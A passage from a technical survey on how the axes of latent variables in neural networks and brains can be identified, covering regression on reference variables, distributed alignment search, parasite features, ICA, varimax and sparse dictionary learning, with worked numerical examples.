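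However, the pattern equals the feature direction only if the variable is uncorrelated with the others. Suppose verbal and mathematical ability both have variance one and a correlation of 0.5. A student with one more unit of verbal ability then has, on average, half a unit more mathematical ability, so the pattern for verbal ability is (1, 0.5). A change of (1, 0.5) adds 13 marks in astronomy, while one unit of verbal ability alone adds 10.

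If we have measured both abilities, we can separate their directions by regressing the activations on both at once. This works poorly when the two measurements are strongly correlated. If they were equal for every student in the sample, even the readout would be undetermined, because the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would all predict verbal ability perfectly.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decide which neurons to stimulate. A neuron's tuning, meaning how its activity depends on a variable, can differ from its influence on that variable. In small networks that Dinc and colleagues trained on a memory task, the weights for input, tuning and influence were closely correlated (0.87 to 0.97). Brains may be different. Dinc and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating neurons disrupted behaviour when the neurons were chosen by their contribution to the network,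 but not when they were chosen by their tuning.

### A network that stores two bits

The 100-neuron memory network of Dinc and colleagues has a connection matrix of rank two and therefore two latent variables. At each time step, each of its two input channels has a 5% chance of sending a pulse of +1 or −1. The network has to output the sign of the latest pulse on each channel, so it needs a two-bit memory, which engineers call a flip-flop.

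The network has four attractors, stable states that it returns to after a small disturbance. A steady input to the first channel removes two of them, presumably the two with the opposite first bit, which would let a pulse overwrite that bit.

The initial coordinates came from a standard matrix factorisation and had no particular relation to the bits. To align the two, Dinc and colleagues recorded 4,000 time points and regressed the network's two outputs on the two latent variables. Changing the basis with the resulting matrix S does not change the connections between neurons.

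Since the outputs are +1 or −1, the aligned attractors lie close to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In a basis changed by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), their coordinates would be close to (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). There would still be four attractors, but the first coordinate would be close to zero for two memories with different first bits, so it would no longer represent the first bit.

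Alignment also settles which neurons are mixed-selective, or "mixed" for short. A neuron that responds to only one of the aligned variables is "sparse". Since the network applies tanh to the weighted sum, two example neurons would have these activities:

| Stored bits | Sparse neuron, weights (1, 0) | Mixed neuron, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| +1, −1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −0.76 | 0 |
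| −1, −1 | −0.76 | −0.96 |

In the trained network, only a few neurons responded strongly to the stored bits, each to just one bit. After a mild random change to the embedding weights, most neurons had different tuning, and some began responding to more than one bit.

For a three-bit version of the task, Dinc and colleagues sorted neurons into 27 groups by treating weights between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. A neuron with weights (0.55, 0.1, −0.7), for example, counts as responding positively to the first bit and negatively to the third. A fixed threshold makes sense only because the reference variables also set the units.

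Some reference variables cannot be aligned with any axis. For example, whether the two bits agree depends on their product, which is uncorrelated with either bit if all four combinations are equally common. A linear regression on the latent variables would then explain none of the product's variance, although they determine it completely.

### References that shape the training

We can also use reference variables during training, before there are any latent variables to align. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) did this for variational autoencoders (VAEs) in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. A VAE has a decoder that generates data from latent variables and an encoder that estimates the latent variables from the data. In an ordinary VAE, the latent variables come from a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian, so we can rotate them without any detectable change, as in factor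 analysis. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that every fixed distribution has a similar problem.

Their identifiable VAE uses an additional observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. The distribution of the latent variables depends on u, but for any given u they are independent of each other. Each latent variable has a density proportional to

Q(zᵢ) exp(Tᵢ(zᵢ)λᵢ(u)),

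where Q and Tᵢ are functions of that variable and λᵢ describes how u affects it. (The general version allows several such terms per variable.) The decoder can be any nonlinear function that never maps two latent states to the same output.

The proof resembles the one for networks with identical predictions. Suppose there is no noise, and compare the probability density of the same observation x under u and under a reference value u₀. The factors that do not depend on u cancel, including everything to do with the decoder, which leaves

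log[p(x | u) / p(x | u₀)] = Σ Tᵢ(zᵢ)(λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)) + a constant that depends only on u.

A second model with the same data distribution must give the same value. With K sufficiently different values of u besides u₀, we get K linear equations. Solving them shows that the vectors of Tᵢ(zᵢ) in the two models are related by an invertible matrix A and a shift. The auxiliary variable therefore reduces an arbitrary nonlinear ambiguity to a linear one.

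Often A must also be a permutation, but it need not be one if u changes only the means of the latent variables. Suppose two Gaussian latent variables are uncorrelated and have variance one for every u, while their means depend on u. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, they are still uncorrelated with variance one, so the rotated variables fit the model equally well.

Now suppose u changes the variances instead, from (1, 1) in one context to (4, 1) in another. After the same rotation, the new variables have a covariance of −1.5 in the second context. This violates the independence assumption, which rules out the rotation. The remaining ambiguity is the order of the variables and a function of each one separately. In this example, Tᵢ is the square, so we can recover the squares of the latent variables but not their signs.

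Here u only has to affect the distributions of the latent variables in sufficiently different ways. Because u does not have to measure any of them, the recovered variables are unlabeled, and someone still has to work out what each one means.

CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis introduced in 2023, uses behaviour to train an encoder for neural recordings through contrastive learning. Training pairs each moment in a recording with another moment of similar behaviour, such as one when a rat was in nearly the same place, and picks several other moments for comparison. It then adjusts the encoder so that the representations of the paired moments are more similar to each other than to those of the comparison moments.

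The loss is a softmax over similarities, so if similarity is an inner product, the log-ratio argument applies again. Under suitable conditions, two optimal encoders then differ at most by an invertible linear map. The behavioural data therefore help determine which information the latent space contains, but fixing the axes still requires a regression or another rule. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, class CEBRA among the behaviour-aligned methods and note that the objectives of these methods do not reward capturing neural states unrelated to the measured behaviour. If hunger affects the recording but nobody measured it, an encoder trained on position may discard it.

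### Linking latent variables to metadata

Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, combine external references with a preference for short formulas. Their method, Edwin, describes how a distribution changes over time, such as the share of particles at each position i and time t. It approximates that share by

exp(−Σₖ ZₜₖYᵢₖ) / Ωₜ,

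where Zₜ holds the latent variables for time t, Yᵢ holds those for position i, and Ωₜ makes the shares add up to one. Only the inner product of Zₜ and Yᵢ matters, so we can offset any invertible change of basis in Yᵢ by changing Zₜ.

To choose among these versions, Edwin searches for a short formula that expresses each entry of Yᵢ in terms of the metadata, here the position x. The user supplies a library of possible terms, such as x, x² and sin x. At the same time, the method searches for short equations that describe how Zₜ changes over time.

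Suppose the particles follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The exponent is then μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so Yᵢ can be (x, x²), with Zₜ equal to (−μ/σ², 1/(2σ²)). Yᵢ could also be (x + x², x²), but this takes three terms instead of two. The preference for short formulas therefore favours (x, x²), although the length of the equations for Zₜ also counts. If the library had contained x + x² as a single term, both versions of Yᵢ would have been equally short.

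Edwin sets the number of terms by minimising n log(εk), where n is the number of data points, ε the mean squared error and k the number of terms. A formula with twice as many terms must therefore have less than half the error to be chosen.

Chung and colleagues report that runs from different random starting points converged to the same latent structure and formulas. They also tested Edwin on a simulated low-rank recurrent network with known latent variables, using canonical correlation analysis to compare these with the variables Edwin recovered. Because that measure ignores invertible linear maps, the test shows that Edwin found the right subspace, but not that it found the right axes.

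### Distributed alignment search

For language models, a reference variable often comes from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. To add 27 and 64, for example, a model might add the last digits, record whether there is a one to carry, and then add the first digits. We can compute the carry for any sum and look for it in the model's hidden states. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, does this by learning a rotation:

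1. Run the model on a base input, such as 27 + 64, and on a source input, such as 18 + 11. The first sum has a carry and the second does not.
2. Multiply both hidden states by an orthogonal matrix Q, replace one or more coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, and multiply by Qᵀ to return to the original coordinates.
3. Let the model continue from the modified state. If the chosen coordinates represent the carry, the answer should now be 81 instead of 91.
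4. Repeat this for many pairs and adjust Q until the model's answers match those of the algorithm.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the modified model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

If we replace only one coordinate, the modified state is

h′ = h_b + (q·(h_s − h_b))q,

where h_b and h_s are the base and source states and q is the matching row of Q. The vector q appears twice, first as a readout and then as a steering direction. A general invertible map allows a separate readout w and direction f with w·f = 1. In both cases, DAS tests the direction through its effect on the output, which ordinary probing does not do. If we replace several coordinates at once, only the subspace they span matters, because rotating them among themselves leads to the same modified state.

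*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under interventions from knowing where each variable is represented, which requires a correspondence between variables and separate blocks of coordinates. It also describes how to transfer this correspondence to a reparameterised model. In DAS, multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix S changes the alignment from Q to QS⁻¹, which is orthogonal only if S is. DAS restricted to rotations can therefore succeed on one model and fail on an equivalent one wherever the architecture allows stretching, as it does for attention keys.

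### Unrestricted maps fit almost any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables, but a model might store them nonlinearly. One could therefore replace Q with any invertible function. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, which makes the test meaningless.

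The theorem's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states, and that for every possible output, each layer has some hidden state that leads to it. The first means that a hidden state contains all the information about its input. A sufficiently complicated function can extract that information, compute the algorithm's variable and place the result in its own coordinate. Swapping this coordinate can produce combinations that no real input produces, and the function can map these to whatever hidden states give the required output. The theorem also assumes that there are enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm and that the set of possible inputs is countable.

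Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such functions can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

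A small network that compared pairs of vectors gave similar results. With rotations, accuracy fell in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were no longer available there in linear form. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. But accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every type of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it.

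One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as somewhat plausible, since later parts of a system can easily use linearly decodable information. When it appeared, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to expect linear features. In their experiments, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability during training but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

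The other reply is to test the map on inputs that differ enough from the training data. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences, which suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names. A test on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this.

### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that neither restricting the map nor testing it on held-out data is always enough. They started with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and added a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output.

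Suppose a hidden state has two relevant coordinates. The first is the new neuron, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The second is grammatical number, and the model writes "are" if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). With the readout (1, 0) and the direction (1, 1), replacing the gender of "man" with that of "woman" gives

(−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1),

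and the model writes "are". It appears to use gender to choose the verb, although it never does. This is the freedom left by a single reference: the readout is fixed, but the direction can be (1, s) for any s, so the map can choose one that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

A rotation has less freedom because the readout and the direction must be the same vector. The best it can do at 45 degrees is move the state to (0, 0), the boundary between "is" and "are". If the number coordinate had started at −0.5, the rotation would have moved it to 0.5 and changed the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features exist for general linear maps if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They need stricter conditions for rotations.

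Experiments on real models used a rotation followed by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix on two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. The same method also found an apparent carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations alone had failed.

To check whether the carry variable was real, the researchers moved hidden states around the two-dimensional space and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry formed clearly separate groups, but both groups lay in the region where the answer did not change. The answer changed only when they moved the state in another direction. They also tested a genuine feature, whether the subject of an ordinary sentence was singular or plural, and found that each group lay in the region that produced its own verb form. This difference between the two variables does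 not depend on the basis, because an invertible linear map transforms the points and the regions together.

Removing the two dimensions reduced Llama's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. This suggests that the model barely needs the original two for addition. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. But they could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no algorithm for addition would do.

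Some researchers disagree about which of these cases are errors. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions that use a direction with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also lie partly along such a direction, so using one does not prove that an explanation is wrong. Sutter and colleagues instead ask whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, but offer only sufficient conditions for this, such as there being no reason for the model to connect gender with verb number.

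### The choice of references

Even when a model clearly uses the information in a set of references, other references may describe that information equally well. In the flip-flop network, we could measure half the sum of the two bits and half their difference instead of the bits. These are also independent weighted sums of the latent variables, so regression would fit them just as well and would again fix all K² parameters.

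However, the labels of the neurons would change. The sparse neuron in the table would have weights (1, 1) and count as mixed, and the mixed neuron would have weights (2, 0) and count as sparse. Regression finds the variables the observer chose to measure, and the quality of the fit gives no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

The few strongly tuned neurons in Dinc and colleagues' network each responded to only one bit. This favors treating the individual bits as the more natural variables only if we prefer sparse weights, and that preference has to be justified separately.

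## Fixing the basis with independence or sparsity

Regression on reference variables fixes the basis of the flip-flop network, but it fits half the sum and half the difference of the two stored bits as well as it fits the bits themselves. Without outside measurements, we can still narrow down the basis by assuming something about the latent variables. Researchers mostly assume either that the variables are statistically independent or that only a few are active at once. For the flip-flop network, these two assumptions lead to different variables.

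### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the K entries of s, called sources, are independent. By convention, each source has mean zero and variance one.

ICA begins by whitening the data, which reduces the ambiguity from GL_K(R) to the orthogonal maps. The whitened data are therefore a rotated and possibly reflected version of the sources.

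To find the rotation, ICA looks for coordinates that are independent, not just uncorrelated. Hyvärinen and colleagues justify this with a theorem. Suppose the independent sources s have finite variance, their log-densities have continuous second derivatives, and at most one source is Gaussian. If the entries of As are also independent, then A has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. Two sets of independent sources for the same data can therefore differ only in order, sign and scale, and the variance convention fixes the scale.

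The two-dimensional case shows why Gaussian sources are the exception. Let q₁ and q₂ be the logarithms of the two sources' densities, and rotate the sources by an angle θ to get x₁ and x₂. The log-density of the pair is q₁(s₁) + q₂(s₂), where s₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ and s₂ = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, this must equal a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so differentiating once with respect to each gives zero:

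sin θ cos θ [q₁″(s₁) − q₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

If θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the equation holds, but the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. For any other angle, q₁″(s₁) must equal q₂″(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂, so both must be the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so both sources must be Gaussian. Every rotation of two Gaussian sources therefore gives another independent pair. If only one source is Gaussian, these other angles are still ruled out, because the second derivative of the other source's log-density varies.

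Many ICA algorithms search for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. For example, the Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6. If we mix two independent Laplace sources of equal variance at 45 degrees, each mixture has a kurtosis of 4.5, closer to the Gaussian value of 3. In time series, ICA can separate even Gaussian sources if each has a different pattern of correlation over time, or if their variances change over time in different ways.

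Independence is a strong assumption. If verbal and mathematical ability have a correlation of 0.5, ICA cannot return them, because whitening makes its outputs uncorrelated. The theorem also requires linear mixing. Georges Darmois showed in 1952 that with nonlinear mixing, we can start from almost any function of the data and construct a second variable independent of it. We can then learn very little about the true sources from independence alone.

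### Simple structure and varimax

Psychologists had a practical answer to the rotation problem long before ICA. In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that gives each test non-zero weights on as few factors as possible, a criterion he called simple structure. By his own account, the proposal met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Thurstone rotated factors by hand, plotting them in pairs. He trusted a solution if the points formed two streaks from the origin along the axes, but found no choice of axes convincing if the points filled a circle evenly.

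Henry Kaiser's varimax method, published in 1958, automated the choice of rotation. It picks the rotation that makes the squared entries within each column of the table of factor values vary most. If the table has two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squares in each column are 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25. After a 45-degree rotation, all the squares are 0.5 and the variance is zero, so varimax selects the original axes over the rotated ones.

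All such rotations fit the data equally well, so statistics textbooks usually present them as a convenience. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that varimax can recover real factors. If the factors are independent and heavy-tailed (each with a kurtosis above 3), varimax recovers them up to order and sign, given unlimited data.

We can see why from the kurtosis. For factors with mean zero and variance one, the variance of the squares is the kurtosis minus 1, so varimax maximises the total kurtosis. Let eᵢ be the excess kurtosis of factor i, which is its kurtosis minus 3. A rotated factor is a weighted sum of the originals, with squared weights that add up to one, and its excess kurtosis is Σ wᵢ⁴eᵢ. Since wᵢ⁴ is smaller than wᵢ² unless wᵢ is 0, 1 or −1, mixing lowers the total whenever every eᵢ is positive.

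The same formula shows that varimax fails when the factors are uniformly distributed. Their excess kurtosis is −1.2, and mixing them raises it towards zero, so varimax selects the most thoroughly mixed axes. ICA can handle this case because it only needs the factors to be non-Gaussian.

Rohe and Zeng connect heavy tails to Thurstone's zeros with a second theorem, which shows that any variable that equals zero with probability between 5/6 and 1 has a kurtosis above 3, provided its fourth moment is finite. For example, a yes-or-no variable that is true for 10% of students has a kurtosis of 8.1, while one that is true for half of them has a kurtosis of 1. Looking for zeros is therefore also an indirect check that varimax can identify the rotation.

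They also applied the method to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words each article contained. The eight leading principal components showed Thurstone's streaks at various angles, and varimax turned the streaks onto the axes. The streaks are good evidence that the factors have heavy tails, but not that they are independent. If every article lay on a streak, the factors would be dependent, because whenever one was active the others would not be.

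Later work keeps the assumption of independent, heavy-tailed factors. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) uses it for a variant of varimax that finds the factors one at a time. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study when varimax still works as the number of factors grows or the tails become lighter.

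### Sparsity in two dimensions

Sparsity can fix the axes without assuming independence. Suppose every student has either verbal or mathematical talent but never both, so all the points lie on the two axes. Each point then has one non-zero coordinate, but would have two if we rotated the axes by 45 degrees. For a point at distance one from the origin, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates) is |cos θ| + |sin θ| after a rotation by θ, which is smallest at multiples of 90 degrees. Minimising the number of non-zero coordinates therefore gives the same axes as minimising the L1 norm, up to order and sign.

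The L1 norm is easier to minimise, because it changes smoothly with the angle except where a coordinate crosses zero. But it depends on scale. Doubling the length of every basis direction halves every coordinate, and therefore the norm. Methods that use it therefore usually fix the lengths of the directions.

Exact sparsity does not require whitening. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) moves the two lines of students to the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are no longer perpendicular, but they are still the only two directions that describe every student with a single non-zero coordinate. Sparsity can therefore reduce GL_K(R) directly to reordering and rescaling. In this example, there must be students on both lines. If nobody had mathematical talent, the data would determine only one direction.

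Independence and sparsity can conflict, as they do in the flip-flop network. Its four memories lie close to (±1, ±1). After a 45-degree rotation, they lie close to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41), so each has only one coordinate far from zero, and its L1 norm has fallen from about 2 to about 1.41. A preference for sparse values therefore selects the sum and difference of the bits, as does varimax, because the rotation raises the kurtosis from 1 to 2. ICA instead selects the bits themselves, which are independent if all four memories are equally common. The sum and difference are dependent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not.

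A preference for sparse weights, by contrast, favours the bits, so an appeal to sparsity has to specify what is supposed to be sparse.

### More directions than dimensions

ICA normally finds at most as many sources as there are dimensions, but a sparse description can use more. Let D be a dictionary, a matrix whose m columns are directions in a d-dimensional space, with m larger than d. We write each activation vector as x = Da, where the code a is k-sparse, meaning at most k of its m entries are non-zero.

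Because m is larger than d, x = Da has infinitely many solutions for each x. At most one of them is k-sparse if the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, is large enough. For example, a dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) has a spark of 3, because any two columns are linearly independent but the three together are dependent.

If the spark of D is greater than 2k, every k-sparse code is unique. To prove this, suppose two different k-sparse codes a and b give the same vector. Then D(a − b) = 0, and a − b has at most 2k non-zero entries. The corresponding columns of D are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 2k, which contradicts the assumption.

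The three directions in the plane have spark 3, which is greater than 2k when k = 1, so codes with one non-zero entry are unique. Codes with two non-zero entries are not, because the point (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two directions and about 1.41 times the third. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark of a large dictionary is generally infeasible, so researchers use the cosines between columns instead. If all columns have length one and no two have a cosine above μ in absolute value, then μ(2k − 1) < 1 guarantees that k-sparse codes are unique. (Wang and colleagues give the condition as μ(k − 1) < 1, which is too weak because for k = 1 it holds even if two columns are identical.)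 With μ = 0.1, the correct condition guarantees uniqueness only for k ≤ 5, though the true limit may be much higher.

So far we have assumed that we know the dictionary, but in interpretability research we have to learn it from the activations. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same spark condition is enough to identify the dictionary if there are enough suitable examples. Any dictionary with m columns that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes must then match the original up to the order and scale of its columns.

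For k = 1, the proof uses one example along each column of D. In a rival dictionary, each example must be a multiple of a single column. Two examples cannot share a column, because they would then be parallel and the spark of D would be 2. The m examples therefore match the m rival columns one to one.

For larger k, examples that use the same k columns span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough such examples, k columns of the rival dictionary must span the same subspace. We can then isolate single columns by intersecting subspaces. For example, the plane spanned by columns 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by columns 1 and 3 in the line along column 1.

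This argument requires examples of every combination of k columns. If the codes are random, k + 1 examples per combination are enough for any given dictionary. With 100 columns and k = 5, that is about 452 million examples. Hillar and Sommer also construct a set of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition, but for the same values the set would contain about 28 quadrillion examples. Experiments with moderate compression suggest that far fewer are enough in practice.

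The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction and a known number of columns, and it does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the dictionary. If two concepts always occur together in a model's training text, no examples separate them.

### The directions change but the codes do not

If we change the basis of the activations with an invertible matrix S, then x = Da becomes Sx = (SD)a. The dictionary changes from D to SD, but the code a stays the same. The spark stays the same too, because SDv is zero exactly when Dv is zero.

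In a dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the point (0, 3) has the code (0, 3, 0). The matrix S with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) moves the point to (3, 3) and the second column to (1, 1), so the code is still (0, 3, 0), but two neurons are now active instead of one. A sparse code therefore identifies directions in the data but does not make the neurons' axes meaningful. A sparse autoencoder can find the same features in a rotated model even if none of them lies along an axis.

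Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that illustrates this with photographs. Sparse coding of 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images normally produces a dictionary of short, striped edges at various angles. In the experiment, a random matrix first halved the number of dimensions in each patch, and the dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. But correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the striped edges, so the codes were still meaningful even though the matrix was not invertible.

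The same idea has helped with brain recordings. An electrode in a rat's hippocampus picks up the combined signals of many neurons that respond to different places. Sparse coding separated these signals into components that each respond to one place, although researchers had long thought the signals contained little information about the rat's position. In both cases, researchers used sparsity to find the components, then compared them with an outside measurement, the original image or the rat's position, to learn what they represented.

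In practice, reconstruction is not exact, so the result depends on the basis. Methods usually minimise the squared error ‖x − Da‖². In the new basis, this becomes ‖S(x − Da)‖², which equals the old error for every x and a only if S is orthogonal.

Suppose we approximate x = (1, 0.8) using only one of the two axes. Keeping the first coordinate gives a squared error of 0.64 and keeping the second gives 1, so the best code is (1, 0). If we double the second coordinate of both the data and the dictionary, the errors become 2.56 and 1, so the best code becomes (0, 0.8). The method now selects a different feature for the same activation.

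An attention head's values permit any invertible linear map, so sparse autoencoders trained on the values of two equivalent models could find different features. This is less of a concern in a residual stream with RMSNorm, which permits only rotations and an overall scale. Measuring the reconstruction error as (x − Da)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − Da), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, gives the same result in every basis.

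### When single neurons match single variables

Under some conditions, training can align neurons with individual variables. In their first theorem, Zhou and Klindt prove that a large enough network recovers the hidden variables up to a linear map. They then prove two more results that remove the remaining mixing.

The result about neurons assumes that the label comes first and the hidden variables depend on it, as when someone decides to write a "7" and then draws it. It also assumes that all labels are equally common and that, given the label, the hidden variables are independent and exponentially distributed, so they are never negative and usually small. Their average sizes depend on the label, but their joint entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, is the same for every label.

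The network must have exactly as many neurons as there are hidden variables, and its activations cannot be negative. Training is assumed to find the network with the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activation, among those with the lowest loss and a fixed amount of variance within each class. Under these conditions, every neuron encodes exactly one hidden variable, multiplied by a positive number.

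To see why, consider a neuron with weights a₁ and a₂ on two independent variables, each with mean one and variance one. Its energy is its variance plus its squared mean:

(a₁² + a₂²) + (a₁ + a₂)² = 2(a₁² + a₂²) + 2a₁a₂.

The energy is 2 with weights (1, 0) and 3 with weights (0.71, 0.71), although the variance is the same. Negative weights would produce negative activations for some inputs, so the last term can only add to the energy. It is zero only if the neuron doesn't mix the variables.

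The energy cost alone would not rule out mixing. A second neuron with weights (0.71, −0.71) would have an energy of 1, so the mixed pair would have a total energy of 4, the same as two unmixed neurons. Non-negativity rules this pair out, because the second neuron's activation would be negative whenever the second variable was larger than the first.

In simulations with five hidden variables and 100 labels, Zhou and Klindt measured how well neurons matched single variables by pairing neurons with variables one to one and averaging the correlations. This mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect match. All the networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map. But without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, neurons moved towards matching single variables only in the networks with exponential variables and non-negative activations.

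They did so slowly. After a million training steps, only three of ten runs had an MCC of at least 0.90. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten did, and they typically reached that level after about 133,500 steps. Zhou and Klindt used this setting to test what happens when an assumption fails:

| Change | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Entropy differs between labels (standard deviation of 2 nats) | 0.662 |
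| The same, but the readout can add a constant to each label's score | 0.962 |
| Variables correlated at 0.5 given the label | 0.968 |
| Gamma distribution instead of exponential | 0.990 |
| Log-normal distribution instead of exponential | 0.668 |
| Each variable's sign flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Each variable's sign flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Linear output, so activations can be negative | 0.968 |
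| No weight decay | 0.829 |

The score of 0.049 probably doesn't mean that the neurons became mixed. If the signs are random, they carry no information about the label, and the log-ratios of the label probabilities are linear in the absolute values of the variables. A network that recovered those absolute values perfectly would have a correlation of about zero with the signed variables.

The result for linear outputs is harder to explain, because the proof assumes non-negative activations, yet with weight decay the neurons aligned almost as well without them. Zhou and Klindt caution that their assumptions are jointly sufficient and that the tests do not show which ones are necessary. They trained with Adam, which is biased toward the coordinate axes, and this may have contributed to the alignment.

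### Sparse variables in a compressed representation

Zhou and Klindt's other result allows more hidden variables than neurons. The labels depend on the hidden variables z through A\*z, where A\* is a matrix with fewer rows than columns. If the variables are k-sparse and the spark of A\* is greater than 2k, a network with enough dimensions to represent A\*z learns a representation from which sparse coding can recover all the variables.

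The proof shows that A\* sends the same vectors to zero as the matrix A for which Az is the part of the learned representation that affects the predictions. If Az = 0, the network gives every label the same probability, and since its predictions are correct, A\*z must be zero too. The two matrices have the same rank, so they send exactly the same vectors to zero and therefore have the same spark. This is the same invariance that sparse codes have, because A is A\* after an invertible change of basis, possibly placed in a larger space.

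However, the theorem guarantees that we can recover z only if we know A. Zhou and Klindt tested recovery with and without A by compressing 16 variables into 8 dimensions, with one, two or three variables active at a time. Given A, the lasso recovered the variables almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression explained only about half of their variance, as expected, because no linear map can recover 16 dimensions from 8. When a standard dictionary-learning algorithm had to learn A from the activations alone, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active variable and clearly lower with more.

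With one active variable, every activation lies on one of 16 lines through the origin. The data therefore determine the dictionary, and we could find it by grouping activations with the same direction. The shortfall at 0.86 must come from the algorithm or its settings. This weakens the paper's claim to explain why sparse autoencoders work, since they also have to learn their dictionary.

The true hidden variables are unknown for real networks, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If interpretable neurons have each captured a true variable, they should have closer counterparts in other networks than less interpretable neurons do. This held for all 12 comparisons among four image models, and more weakly for GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. In the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between interpretability and closeness of match were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically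 significant. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't test its assumptions about sparsity, because neurons that respond to simple, common patterns could be both easier to interpret and easier to match. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their argument is whether a true sparse process underlies real data.

### Assumptions that leave rotations free

Many constraints on a representation do not fix its axes. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) examines the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a training method in which an encoder learns to give two views of the same scene similar representations. One version requires whitened outputs to stop the encoder from giving every input the same representation. Rotating the outputs preserves both the whitening and the distances between views, so the objective cannot determine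 the axes.

The ambiguity can be much larger than a rotation. If both views determine the state of the scene, every whitened function of that state gives identical outputs for the two views and is therefore optimal. With 60 possible states and an 8-dimensional representation, the optimal encoders form a family with 436 free parameters, of which rotations account for only 28. In ICA, whitening leaves only a rotation because ICA assumes the data are a linear mixture of the sources.

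Li also lists constraints on the mixing weights. Limiting their overall size or rank still allows every rotation, as does adding noise with a known, constant covariance. Requiring non-negative weights usually leaves a continuous family of rotations. For example, rotating the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) by 10 degrees gives (2.14, 0.64) and (1.33, 1.80), all still positive. Non-negativity narrows the choice to permutations only in special cases, such as weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because non-negativity is usually not enough, Zhou and Klindt also need the energy cost.

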